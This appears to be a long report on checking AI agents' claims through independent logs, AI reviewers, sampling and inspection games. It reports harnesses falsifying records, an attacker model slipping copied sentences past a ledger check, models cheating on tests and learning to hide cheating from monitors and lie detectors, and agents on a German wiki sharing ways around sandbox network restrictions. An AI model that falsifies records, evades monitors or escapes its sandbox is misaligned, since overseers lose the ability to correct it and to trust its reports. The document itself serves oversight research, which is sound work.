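| Email 19: the agent's, server's and gateway's logs agree on the recipient and attachment, and the server holds the user's approval | Email complies | Three separately written records match |
| Email 23: the agent's window logged a confirmation and the gateway delivered the email, but the server's complete log has no grant | Email violates the policy, so March claim contradicted | A confirmation is not a grant |
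| Email 31: the agent's log names no grant, and the server's log for that hour is lost | Email undecidable | There may have been a grant |
| A further email appears in the gateway's log but not in the agent's signed log | Email undecidable | A person may have sent it from the same account |

The confirmation for email 23 came from the agent's own interface, so it isn't independent evidence that the user approved. The user may have clicked "OK", but the policy required a grant on a server that the agent's team does not control, and there wasn't one. The missing grant shows a violation, but it doesn't show who was responsible or whether anyone meant to break the rule.

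No surviving record contains a grant for email 31, but the server lost an hour of its log when the company moved its storage, and the grant could have been in that hour. The missing grant therefore doesn't show that email 31 was also a violation. Zhao and colleagues would have the auditor report the lost log as a record-keeping failure, separately from the verdict on the email.

Companies usually offer signed logs for the case in the last row. The agent's log lists three emails, its signature is valid and nobody appears to have altered an entry, but the gateway's log lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have used the account. To find out which happened, the auditor needs something like the gateway's record of which program connected. A company can avoid this uncertainty by giving the agent an account that nobody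 else uses.

Email 23 is the only one of these that contradicts the March claim. Without it, the claim would still be unsupported until someone matched every March delivery in the gateway's log to a grant.

The case illustrates the method but doesn't test it. Zhao and colleagues suggest a test in which researchers plant known violations, delete some of the records, re-sign the shortened logs and count how often auditors reach the right verdict, which may be "undecidable".

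### What hash chains and signatures protect

Companies often describe signed or hash-chained logs as tamper-proof. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint also covers the fingerprint before it. For a log of three emails, with H as the function that computes the fingerprint:

h1 = H(entry 1)

h2 = H(h1, entry 2)

h3 = H(h2, entry 3)

If someone later changes the first entry, h1 changes, and so do h2 and h3. Anyone who kept the old h3 can see that the log has changed. A digital signature on h3 also shows that the holder of a particular key vouched for all three entries.

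The holder of the key can still cheat by changing the first entry, recalculating all three fingerprints and signing the result. To guard against this, the team can give an outside party a copy of h3 when it writes the third entry. The h3 in a rewritten log then won't match that copy.

None of this reveals an email that never entered the log. If the agent sends four emails and the harness records three, the harness calculates h3 from those three, signs it and lodges it, and every check passes. Numbering the entries doesn't help, because the harness gives the next number to the next email it records. The chain also doesn't show whether an entry was true when the harness wrote it, because false entries get fingerprints in the same way as true ones.

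The draft standard *prEN 18229-1*, discussed below, defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness". A hash chain shows only that the entries have not changed since a certain moment, so on its own it provides neither.

### How well people and models can check a harness's record

The problem also arises outside constructed cases. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, OpenHands and Cline. It left out Claude Code because its source is not public. In all 16, only the harness wrote the record. Fourteen either kept no lasting record of a session or rewrote or deleted parts of it in normal operation. The other two, aider and DeepSeek's harness, kept a record and only added to it, and DeepSeek's also calculated a checksum over its record.

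Claude Sonnet 5 did the scoring, with three separate readings for each judgement. A DeepSeek model repeated the audit and also found no framework with a tamper-evident record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness.

The team then tested a hash chain in 28 runs with a harness that falsified its record as it wrote. In 14 runs the harness left out one of the model's replies, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The harness's own hash chain verified every time, as the theory predicts, because the harness had hashed the false version from the start.

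A careful reader might still notice that something was wrong. To test this, Dai and colleagues ran 14 programming tasks in five harnesses. Eight of the tasks reproduced failures from real software in small new projects, and six came from a public benchmark of software bugs. They then asked models from three vendors to read the resulting records and identify what the agent had done, what the fault was and whether anyone had altered the record.

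The readers were good at naming the fault. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 91% of the main runs. It had also driven those runs, but it still named the fault in 83% and 88% of the runs driven by two other vendors' models. The readers were much worse at judging the record itself. The best reader noticed only half of the alterations, and the two readers that named the fault most often could not tell what a harness had left out.

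The readers also had to cite passages as evidence and say whether anything independent confirmed each one. The share they called confirmed was 18 to 55 percentage points higher than the passages' origins justified. An overseer who asks a model to review a transcript may therefore get a correct diagnosis but be wrongly told that independent evidence supports it.

### Comparing two records in both directions

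Dai and colleagues added a second writer, which keeps its own record of the same events and is outside the control of the agent and its harness. Every harness has to send requests to a model and act on a computer, so they put a logger at each of those points. One logged every request to the model and every reply, and the other logged every program that started and every file that changed. The team stored these entries in a ledger that the harness could not write to.

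A program then splits the harness's record into units, such as messages and tool results, and compares them with the ledger. A unit that appears only in the ledger shows that the harness left something out, while one that appears only in the record shows that the harness invented or changed something. For example, if the record ends with a statement that all tests passed, but the ledger has no such message from the model, the program reports the statement without having to judge whether it sounds plausible.

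Some mismatches are not caused by deception. Cline, for example, shortened long tool results to 8,000 characters before sending them to the model but kept the full version in its record. The program therefore needs a list of exemptions for each record format, and a list that is too broad could cause it to miss a falsehood. Except in the first row, the results below come from records the program was given one at a time, as an auditor would be.

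| Test | Alterations reported | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harness that falsified its record while writing | 28 of 28 | not given |
| Five record formats, runs driven by a DeepSeek model | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 with exemptions added later |
| Three harnesses, runs driven by GPT-5.5 | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two more harnesses, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The GPT-5.5 runs are the best evidence, because the team committed all the rules and exemptions before the first run. In the DeepSeek runs, the team wrote some of the exemptions after seeing the records, which cut the false alarms from 37 to one. An overseer who adopts the method for a new harness should expect to make similar adjustments.

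The zeros in the last two rows come only from the check for invented or changed material. In 15 of the 84 unaltered GPT-5.5 records, the check for omissions found tool calls that SWE-agent, one of the harnesses, had left out because of how it works. A missing entry in a harness's record is therefore weak evidence of an intention to hide it.

The true false-alarm rate could also be above zero, even though there were no false alarms in 84 records. If the runs were independent, a true rate of 3.5% would still give no false alarms about one time in 20. A company that runs thousands of agent sessions a day could have dozens of false alarms to look into.

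A rule that never flags anything would also produce no false alarms, so the team compared each of 199 unaltered records with the ledger from a different run. The program flagged all 199.

### Ways around the ledger

An attacker who knows the rules is harder to catch. Dai and colleagues gave a model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked it to add one undetectable falsehood to each of 50 records, twice. The checking program caught all 65 attempts that used newly written text. The other 35 copied a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record, and all of them passed, because the program checked only whether the ledger contained the sentence. For example, "All tests pass" could be true halfway through a run and be repeated at the end, when the tests no longer passed.

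A stricter version of the program lets each ledger entry account for only one entry in the record. After a one-line repair, it caught all 50 attempts in the second round, even though the attacker knew about the change. It also flagged two of 21 unaltered Cline records, which the original version had passed.

A harness can also deceive the model. In 14 runs, the team placed a program between the tests and the harness that changed failing test results to passing ones before the model saw them. The model then sincerely reported success, and both the record and the log of model traffic contained the false result. An AI reader with access to the ledger accepted it as true. But the logger on the computer had recorded the test program's exit code, a number that shows whether the program succeeded. The exit code exposed the false result in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide, and there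 were no false alarms in 14 control runs.

An overseer therefore needs to know what each entry in a ledger proves. A log of model traffic shows that the model wrote "the tests pass", not that they passed. When Dai and colleagues gave the ledger to their AI readers, the readers mostly cited the agent's own words from it, so the share of evidence with independent confirmation hardly rose.

The ledger can't fully verify the last tool result of each run. That result never goes back to the model, so the traffic log doesn't contain it, and the computer's log has only its exit code. A harness could rewrite the result in its own record, and the comparison would not detect the change. The program also doesn't check the prompts that the harness writes, because only the harness records where they came from.

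This assumes that the harness can't bypass the loggers and that their operator is honest. For the GPT-5.5 runs, the team put each harness on an isolated network whose only exit was the logger, and no other outside connection succeeded. To check the operator, the team retrieved the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls, and every one matched the ledger exactly. Where no provider keeps such copies, the operator could rewrite the ledger without leaving a trace elsewhere.

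The tasks were programming jobs that took at most seven minutes on a closed machine. An agent that uses a browser, a phone line and several suppliers' websites has many more channels to the outside world, and each would need its own logger.

### Choosing a second writer

Most of an agent's important actions pass through somebody else's system, so companies already have many records that the agent did not write. Each one covers only part of what happened.

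| Second writer | What its record can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mail gateway | That a message went out, when and to whom | Who sent it from a shared account, and whether anyone approved it |
| Authorization server | That an account approved an action with particular details | Whether the action took place |
| Bank | That a payment left an account and where it went | What the user told the agent to do |
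| Model provider | What the harness sent to the model and what came back | What happened on the computer or in the world |

An overseer often needs two of these records to settle a claim. For the March emails, the overseer needs both the gateway's record of what was sent and the authorization server's record of what the user approved.

An auditor also has to be able to match the records to the same event. In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, Luitel (2026), who teaches artificial intelligence at the University of the Cumberlands, gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway, and the shop accepts the order because the user gave the agent general access to the account weeks earlier. The shop has the order, the payment service has the charge and the agent's provider has the instruction.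 All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the instruction.

Luitel proposes giving each task a random reference number that every company involved stores with its own record. The agent's provider would also sign a statement of the task's limits, such as "no purchase", and the shop would check it before taking the order. Google's Agent Payments Protocol already creates records of the limits a user has approved, but it does not specify how long companies must keep them or who bears the loss.

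A person asked to confirm each action separately may approve them without paying much attention. Zhao and colleagues recommend one approval for a defined batch, such as a grant that lists the twelve suppliers and the file to send them. An auditor can check that grant against the gateway's log as easily as twelve separate ones, but no grant shows that the person understood what it allowed.

The software for a second writer is fairly small. Dai and colleagues needed about 230 lines of standard components, plus 15 to 26 lines for each record format. In the last set of runs in the table, the ledger needed to be 1.08 times the size of the records it checked, but the team's version was 2.78 times their size because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step and the ledger kept each copy. The harder work is making sure the agent has no other route and updating the rules when a harness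 changes its format.

The loss of privacy may be a bigger drawback. A complete log of model traffic includes a copy of every contract, customer letter and medical note that the agent reads, and a second party holds that log. Zhao and colleagues advise keeping only the fields that the decision rule needs, and limiting access and retention time. For the March claim, the gateway could store the sender, the recipient, the time and a hash of the attachment, but not the text of the emails. An overseer then couldn't check whether the emails gave the right delivery dates, so the company has to decide in advance which claims it wants to be able to settle.

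Even Luitel's random reference numbers carry some risk, because someone can use a number that appears in several companies' records to link a person's activity across them. Luitel suggests making each number short-lived and visible only to the companies involved in the task.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logs for high-risk AI systems, a category that depends on what a system is for, so an agent that emails suppliers may fall outside it. Under the rule on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after the system goes on sale, and let the organisations that use it monitor its operation.

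Article 12 specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces from a distance. Those logs must record at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The Act gives no specific guidance on which data other systems should record, as the appliedAI Institute notes. Article 12 does not require a second writer for any system, so a company could comply with a log that only its own harness writes.

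None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. They now apply from these dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include remote biometric identification
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that the EU already regulates under the laws listed in Annex I

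A system in use before the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. For high-risk systems intended for public authorities, providers and the authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

Providers must keep these logs for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19*, the duty covers logs that the high-risk system generates automatically and that the provider controls. It would not normally cover a bank's or mail company's own log, so the independent record could disappear before the agent's. An overseer who expects to need the independent record should agree on a retention period with whoever keeps it.

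*prEN 18229-1*, one of two draft standards that fill in some of the detail, comes from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN). It explains traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct how a system was functioning from "the logs automatically generated by an AI system". By the two-histories argument, such logs can't rule out an omission. Their purpose is also narrower than an overseer's, because they are meant to let an authority or the provider verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

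The international draft, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, leaves more room for an outside logger, because its definition allows the logging component to be part of the AI system or "linked with" it. The draft also warns that logging adds cost and complexity and can slow a system down. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), the draft lets third parties, such as outside auditors, see the logs only if they have permission and can guarantee to store them securely and delete them when they no longer need them.

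Neither standard was final in June, when Smith (2026) described their progress in *Two standards, one architecture*. CEN's catalogue lists publication dates of 30 May 2027 for the European standard and 14 June 2027 for CEN's version of the international one. If those dates hold, companies will have about six months before the first deadline.

In the United States, the AI AGENT Act, a Senate bill introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for a user to keep real-time records of what they do. Luitel points out that it would not expressly require evidence that connects one company's records with another's. A 2026 draft proposed to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, comes closer to requiring such evidence. *Agent Auditing Architecture* would combine audit records, records of an agent's interactions and receipts into a single trail that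 others can verify.

For now, a company that buys an agent has to get this protection through its contract. Zhao and colleagues advise buyers to ask the vendor who writes each record, which records the agent does not write, and whether the buyer or its auditor can obtain those records. For the freight agent, the contract could give the buyer a right to the mail gateway's complete log for each month, supplied by a team that does not run the agent.

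## How much a match proves and how many claims to check

Suppose the freight company runs a program that compares each of the agent's reports with the mail gateway's log and flags any that don't match. Some flags will be false alarms, perhaps because a supplier has changed its email address. The chance that a flagged report is false depends on how accurate the check is and on how common false reports were in the first place. Bayes' rule combines the two:

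odds after the check = odds before the check × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a check's result is how many times more often that result occurs for a false report than for a true one. If the check flags 90% of false reports and 2% of true ones, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.02, or 45. If 1% of reports are false, the odds that a report is false are 1 to 99 before the check. A flag raises them to 45 to 99, a 31% chance. Out of 10,000 reports, 100 are false and 9,900 are true. The check flags 90 of the false reports and 198 of the true ones, so most flags are false alarms.

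If a second, independent check with the same rates also flags the report, the odds that the report is false rise by another factor of 45, to 2,025 to 99, or a 95% chance. But a new program that only rereads the same log in the same way flags the same 288 reports, so the chance stays at 31%.

The rule also shows how much a match lowers the chance that a report is false. The check passes 10 false reports and 9,702 true ones, so a match lowers that chance from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 970. A second independent match lowers it to about 1 in 9,500, but repeating the same check doesn't lower it further. A match leaves more doubt if the agent lies often. If one report in five were false, the chance after a single match would still be about 1 in 40.

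### When two checks fail together

Two checks are independent in this sense if a false report that gets past one is no likelier than any other false report to get past the other, and if the same holds for false alarms about true reports. Most pairs of checks fall somewhere between independence and repetition. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that both make a mistake on the same item:

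P(both wrong) = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) × p₂ × (1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors. Applied to the two checks on 10,000 reports, the formula gives these results:

| Correlation of errors | False reports flagged by both | True reports flagged by both | Chance that a report with two flags is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 81 | 4 | 95% |
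| 0.1 | 82 | 23 | 78% |
| 0.3 | 84 | 62 | 57% |
| 1 (repetition) | 90 | 198 | 31% |

Even a weak correlation does a lot of damage, because independent checks would almost never raise the same false alarm.

Sources often share errors because one has copied another. Three business directories may all name Jane Marsh as Norvale's only director, but if they all copied the company register, and Norvale supplied the register's entry, the overseer has only Norvale's own statement. Shared mistakes can help reveal copying. If two directories misspell a street in the same way, one probably copied the other. A record that seems to confirm the agent's claim can also come from the agent itself, for example if a warehouse clerk marks a pallet "delivered" because the agent emailed to say so.

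Sources can also share data without copying each other's conclusions. A haulier's website and a customer's delivery app may both show a lorry at the port because both read the same GPS tracker. If someone has moved the tracker to another lorry, both will be wrong.

### The Double-Cross system

During the Second World War, German intelligence received reports from spies in Britain that appeared to confirm one another, but MI5, the British security service, controlled the spies. Some had given themselves up, and MI5 had caught others. It was expecting Wulf Schmidt, who parachuted into Cambridgeshire in September 1940, because a captured agent had revealed when he would arrive. Schmidt and others then worked for the British, who decided what they told Germany. The Twenty Committee oversaw the operation, which was called Double Cross after the Roman numeral XX.

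In 1944 these agents helped persuade German commanders that a large army in south-east England would land near Calais. Much of that army did not exist. Juan Pujol García, whom the British called Garbo, reported on it through a network of informants he had invented, and other controlled agents sent reports that were consistent with his.

Suppose a German officer thought that a report of an army in Kent was three times as likely if the army was there as if it wasn't. If he treated five such reports as independent, he would multiply the odds that the army was there by 3⁵, or 243. But the British would have sent the same five reports without any army, so the correct likelihood ratio for all five together was about 1.

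The Germans did have some evidence from outside the network. Some of the V-1 flying bombs they fired at London that summer carried radio transmitters, which showed that the bombs were falling short. The agents reported otherwise. Max Wachtel, who commanded the launches, decided that the transmitters must be faulty because he had been assured that the agents were reliable. An overseer would make the same mistake if five AI reviewers approved a report, the one gateway log contradicted it, and the overseer trusted the reviewers.

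### AI models that make the same mistakes

AI reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs drawn from 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair answered wrongly, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable.

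Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much a panel loses this way. Nine models from seven families judged whether one short text followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, and a standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = judges / (1 + (judges − 1) × average correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

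With that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the total above 2.6. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. The answer counted as right was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the judges' "errors" may have been reasonable readings.

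The pattern also appears where answers are less open to interpretation. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

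Choosing a reviewer from a different model family may help only slightly. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models, using simple classifiers that predicted from each model's internal activity whether a claim was true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. How often both reviewers are wrong also depends on their individual error rates, so a more accurate reviewer from the same family may be the better choice.

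An overseer can find some of these shared errors without knowing the answers. If two models each accept both "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", they share an error. On three datasets, after correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that this test exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted. The test misses a shared error when both models accept the false statement and reject the true one.

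Checking a claim with an email gateway's log and an AI reviewer is better than checking it with two AI reviewers, because the two reviewers can share misconceptions that don't affect whether the gateway records an email.

### How many claims to check

An overseer who can't check everything can check a random sample. If a share r of all claims is false, a randomly chosen claim is true with probability 1 − r, and n of them are all true with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one false claim, the overseer needs this probability to be 5% or less. Taking logarithms gives the sample size:

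n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − r)

| Share of claims that are false | Sample for 95% confidence | Sample for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

At 95% confidence, dividing 3 by the rate gives nearly the same answer. The table assumes that the check detects every false claim it examines. If it detects only 90% of them, the overseer should multiply r by 0.9 before calculating the sample size, which raises it from 299 claims to 332. The overseer also has to draw the sample from all the agent's claims, after the agent has made them. Checking 299 claims from one long report gives little evidence about the agent's other reports.

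The same calculation shows why random samples are bad at finding rare lies. A random sample of 299 claims from 10,000 has a 3% chance of including the only false one. In the 50-claim report on Norvale, where only the statement about the sole director was false, checking ten claims at random would find it one time in five. For a 95% chance, the overseer would have to check 48 of the 50. (The formula gives 149 because it assumes the sample is a small fraction of all the claims.) Opening the register entry for the directors would find the lie with a single check.

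Targeted checks suit lies that are rare but would do great harm. Before approving a payment, for example, the overseer should check every claim that could change the decision, such as who owns the supplier and which bank account will receive the money. The overseer should also check a random sample of the other claims, partly because they may have misjudged which claims matter, and partly because an agent that knows which claims always get checked can lie about the rest.

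### When checking deters a lie

Checking claims can expose lies, but the prospect of a check may also prevent them. Economists and mathematicians study this with inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources decides how often to check and the other player decides whether to break the rules. According to *Inspection games*, by Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, these games grew out of work on arms control in the 1960s.

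Suppose a deceiver gains g if a lie goes undetected and loses L if it is caught, while honesty earns zero. The overseer checks a claim with probability q, and a check detects a lie with probability d. The lie is then caught with probability q × d, and its expected payoff is:

(1 − q × d) × g − q × d × L

This is negative, so that lying doesn't pay, when:

q × d > g / (g + L)

If the penalty for being caught, L, is four times the gain from a successful lie, the threshold is 1/5. With a check that detects 90% of lies, the overseer has to check a little more than 22% of claims. If a check detects fewer than one lie in five, even checking every claim won't deter the deceiver. If L is zero, a caught liar loses only the expected gain, and no amount of checking makes lying worse than honesty.

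Once checks have deterred lying, they find nothing, and the overseer is tempted to save money by stopping them. In the simple version of the inspection game in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025), the equilibrium rate of violations is the cost of an inspection divided by the inspector's reward for catching someone. If a check costs £10 and catching a lie is worth £500, the rate is 2%. Harsher penalties don't change that figure, because the inspector responds by checking less. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), Agarwal, Lin and colleagues find the same problem when one AI model audits another.

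*Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) describes how, if the inspector can commit in advance to a random plan, the other player obeys the rules for as long as any inspections remain. A company could make this commitment by having a program randomly select claims to check at a fixed rate, and by forbidding anyone to lower that rate just because recent checks found nothing.

### What an AI system has to lose

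It isn't obvious what L stands for when the deceiver is an AI agent. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that agents do not value money or freedom by default, so it is unclear how fines or imprisonment could deter them. Giving them such values could backfire, because an agent that valued its freedom might resist being shut down. *How to Count AIs* (2026) replies that a goal-directed agent can change its behaviour in response to penalties without feeling fear or desire. On that view, an agent that acts to get a shipment approved loses if a failed check blocks the approval.

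Deterrence also requires that the agent's behaviour change with the chance of being caught. In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) apply nearly the same inequality to two GPT-4.1 agents, a trader that proposes deals and a risk manager that audits some of the trader's claims. Approvals of bad deals stayed low at every audit intensity, so the result is weak evidence of whether the trader was responding to the chance of being caught.

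Warnings change how some models behave, though not necessarily because the models are trying to avoid a loss. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave 60 programming tasks to Claude Sonnet 5.5, with tests that no honest solution could pass. The model cheated on 22 of them. When Ghosh added a sentence to its instructions saying that an AI would review the transcript, it cheated on eight. When the sentence said that a person would review the work, it cheated on six. But when the instructions told it not to write special cases for the tests, without mentioning any checking, it cheated on only one. The model may have taken the notices as information about what the user wanted.

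Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, ran a similar test with five models. A notice that a human auditor would review every file change had no reliable effect overall. When one sentence told the models to follow the specification if a test contradicted it, none of them cheated in any of 280 episodes, across seven models. These results suggest that an overseer should state the rule clearly before relying on the threat of a check.

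Actual punishment may do no better. In a simulated society of AI agents in *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), one agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept offending. It had been instructed to create conflict, and in its reasoning it treated a report against it as more conflict rather than as something to avoid. Penalties on the company that runs an agent avoid this problem, since companies do lose money.

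### Training on the results of checks

"Loss" has its clearest meaning in training, where developers can lower the reward for a lie that a check catches. Agarwal and colleagues likewise define an incentive as a training signal that makes a behaviour more likely. But training also changes how the model lies, so the detection rate in the formula doesn't stay fixed.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, show how far this can shift the threshold. They gave training rewards of +2 for an undetected lie, +1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie. Compared with telling the truth, an undetected lie gained 1 and a detected one lost 2, so by the inspection formula a detection rate above one third should have been enough to deter lying. But with a training method that lets the model try out many answers, the model came to lie mostly when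 the detection rate was below about 70%, because it had found lies that the detector missed. The model lied in 93% of its answers after training with a detector that caught 57% of lies, and in 8% when the detector caught 95%. Keeping the model close to an honest original also prevented evasion, and a method that learned only from fixed pairs of answers produced far fewer lies.

The amount of training matters too. According to OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, a monitor that read a model's reasoning made the model more capable and better aligned when training pressure was low. With prolonged training, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing that it intended to.

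In *Fixed or just hidden?*, Hochberg (2026) works out when a penalty for cheating encourages a model to hide it. Suppose a task earns a reward of 1, which the model forfeits if a check catches it cheating, and hiding the cheating subtracts a fixed amount from the model's payoff. Hiding then raises the expected payoff whenever it lowers the detection rate by more than that amount. If the check catches 90% of open cheating and 30% of hidden cheating, and hiding subtracts 0.05, the detection rate falls by 0.6, so the model does much better by hiding. On a task the model can't do honestly, hidden cheating remains worthwhile until the check catches nearly all of it.

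Penalties don't always fail. Hochberg reanalysed published training runs and found that models passed a visible test much more often than they passed all the tests, a possible sign of cheating, in 21 of 29 runs with no penalty but only 13 of 90 with the heaviest one. Still, Hochberg prefers to remove the reward for cheating, or to reward the model for correctly reporting that a task can't be done. According to Hochberg, OpenAI leaves rewards unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag a training sample, because penalising those samples might teach models to hide misalignment.

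Outside records have an advantage here over detectors that read a model's words or internal activity. Rewording a report won't put an unsent email into the gateway's log. But a model can still learn to make claims that no record covers, such as phone calls, and whether it does so depends on what training pays for them. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, rewarded models for judging whether programs contained bugs. "Correct" earned a payment b without any check, and "buggy" earned r only if the model supplied an example that made the program fail. If the model's examples work with probability p, reporting a bug pays better when:

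p × r > b

One model's examples worked 73.5% of the time, so r had to be at least 1.36 times b. Across seven settings, including logic problems and school mathematics, no run above the equivalent threshold ended with the model giving the unchecked answer in 80% or more of the cases that called for the checked one. Setting the reward for bug reports too high caused the opposite error. At three times the threshold, two models called about half of the correct programs buggy. A developer who trains an agent against outside records therefore has to decide how much to reward claims that the records can't settle. If the reward is the same as for supported claims, the agent does best by making claims that nobody can check.

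An overseer can look for evasion by keeping one outside record out of training and using it only to measure false reports. If the records used in training show fewer false reports while the held-back record shows as many as before, the model has probably learned to avoid the checks. If both show fewer, the model may have stopped lying, or it may have moved to lies that none of the records cover.

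## Finding undisclosed agent activity from public traces

The checks described so far all start from a claim, such as "I emailed all twelve suppliers". But suppose the freight agent also posted the company's prices on a public forum and never mentioned it. The overseer then has no claim to compare with a record, so someone has to search for unreported activity without knowing where to look or whether any exists.

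Nuclear inspectors faced this problem after the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had declared its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and inspectors had regularly checked the material against the declaration and found none missing. After the war, with wider powers from the UN Security Council, they discovered a secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a research centre that inspectors had visited for years.

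The IAEA then began searching for undeclared activity as well. In 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places in countries that adopt it. Analysts also study commercial satellite images, trade data and scientific papers. For a country without the protocol, the agency concludes each year at most that *declared* nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. It extends that conclusion to *all* nuclear material only if the protocol is in force and inspectors have found no sign of undeclared material or activity.

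Inspectors who find a suspicious trace often learn only where to ask for access. In 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two sites in North Korea, partly because satellite images suggested that they held undeclared nuclear waste. North Korea refused, so the agency could not establish what was there. Outsiders who look for undisclosed AI activity have an even weaker position, because they have no right to inspect the company that runs the agents and depend on the traces those agents leave on other people's websites.

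### The German wiki

*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues, 2026) describes about 18,000 posts by AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The four researchers found the posts in late August while searching the web for unauthorised agent activity, and published the report on 4 September. Roughly 17,000 of the posts were on DSEwiki, a 25-year-old German-language wiki for programmers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents used 3,700 different names, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026).

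The posts suggest that the agents were working on timed research tasks, usually with five questions each. They had plenty of time for the first question but sometimes only about a minute for a later one. They used the wiki to share answers, useful links, and ways to get around their restrictions. The researchers believe that the agents were allowed to read the internet but not to write on it.

The wiki's moderator had begun deleting these pages in June, but the software kept earlier edits, so the researchers could rebuild most of the deleted material. The history is incomplete because DSEwiki keeps only edits longer than 64 characters, another of the wikis keeps only those longer than 100, and a few deleted pages are lost. The team published its reconstruction with personal information removed, so others can check its reading of the posts. But the published data leaves out ordinary human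 edits, so anyone who wants to check how the team told agents from people has to go back to the wiki itself.

The edit history is good evidence of what the agents wrote and when, because someone other than the agents or OpenAI kept it. On 19 June, one agent noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and made a backup page with a name starting with "ZZZ". On 20 June, an agent posted a way around network restrictions, and 14 minutes later another agent replied that it had worked, but only a log from the second agent's computer could confirm that it did.

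### Working out who ran the agents

The researchers had four kinds of evidence that the agents were OpenAI's, and each could have misled them.

Usernames can suggest who runs an account, but they are self-reports that anyone can fake. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter) reports that about half the wiki's users had names that suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Agents on the same wiki also impersonated its moderators. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) includes a user's report of an agent from the Chinese company Moonshot that pretended to be Anthropic's Claude Opus for seven hours. A hoax is still an unlikely explanation for the wiki's thousands of posts, since hardly anyone read the wiki and a hoaxer would presumably want an audience.

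The agents reused phrases and page titles and worked on the same obscure questions. These similarities are stronger evidence that the posts are related than that they came from a particular company. Two companies could be testing agents on similar tasks, and a model trained on another model's output may pick up its phrasing.

The agents posted faster than people could, which suggests automation but doesn't identify the operator. The date they stopped is a more useful clue. Addresses related to OpenAI first visited the wiki on 21 June, after the agents had made edits on 26 of the previous 30 days. The edits stopped the next day, apart from a few on 1 and 2 July. The researchers think OpenAI probably discovered the posts and intervened. But a test due to end that week would have left much the same pattern, and the July edits mean any intervention was incomplete.

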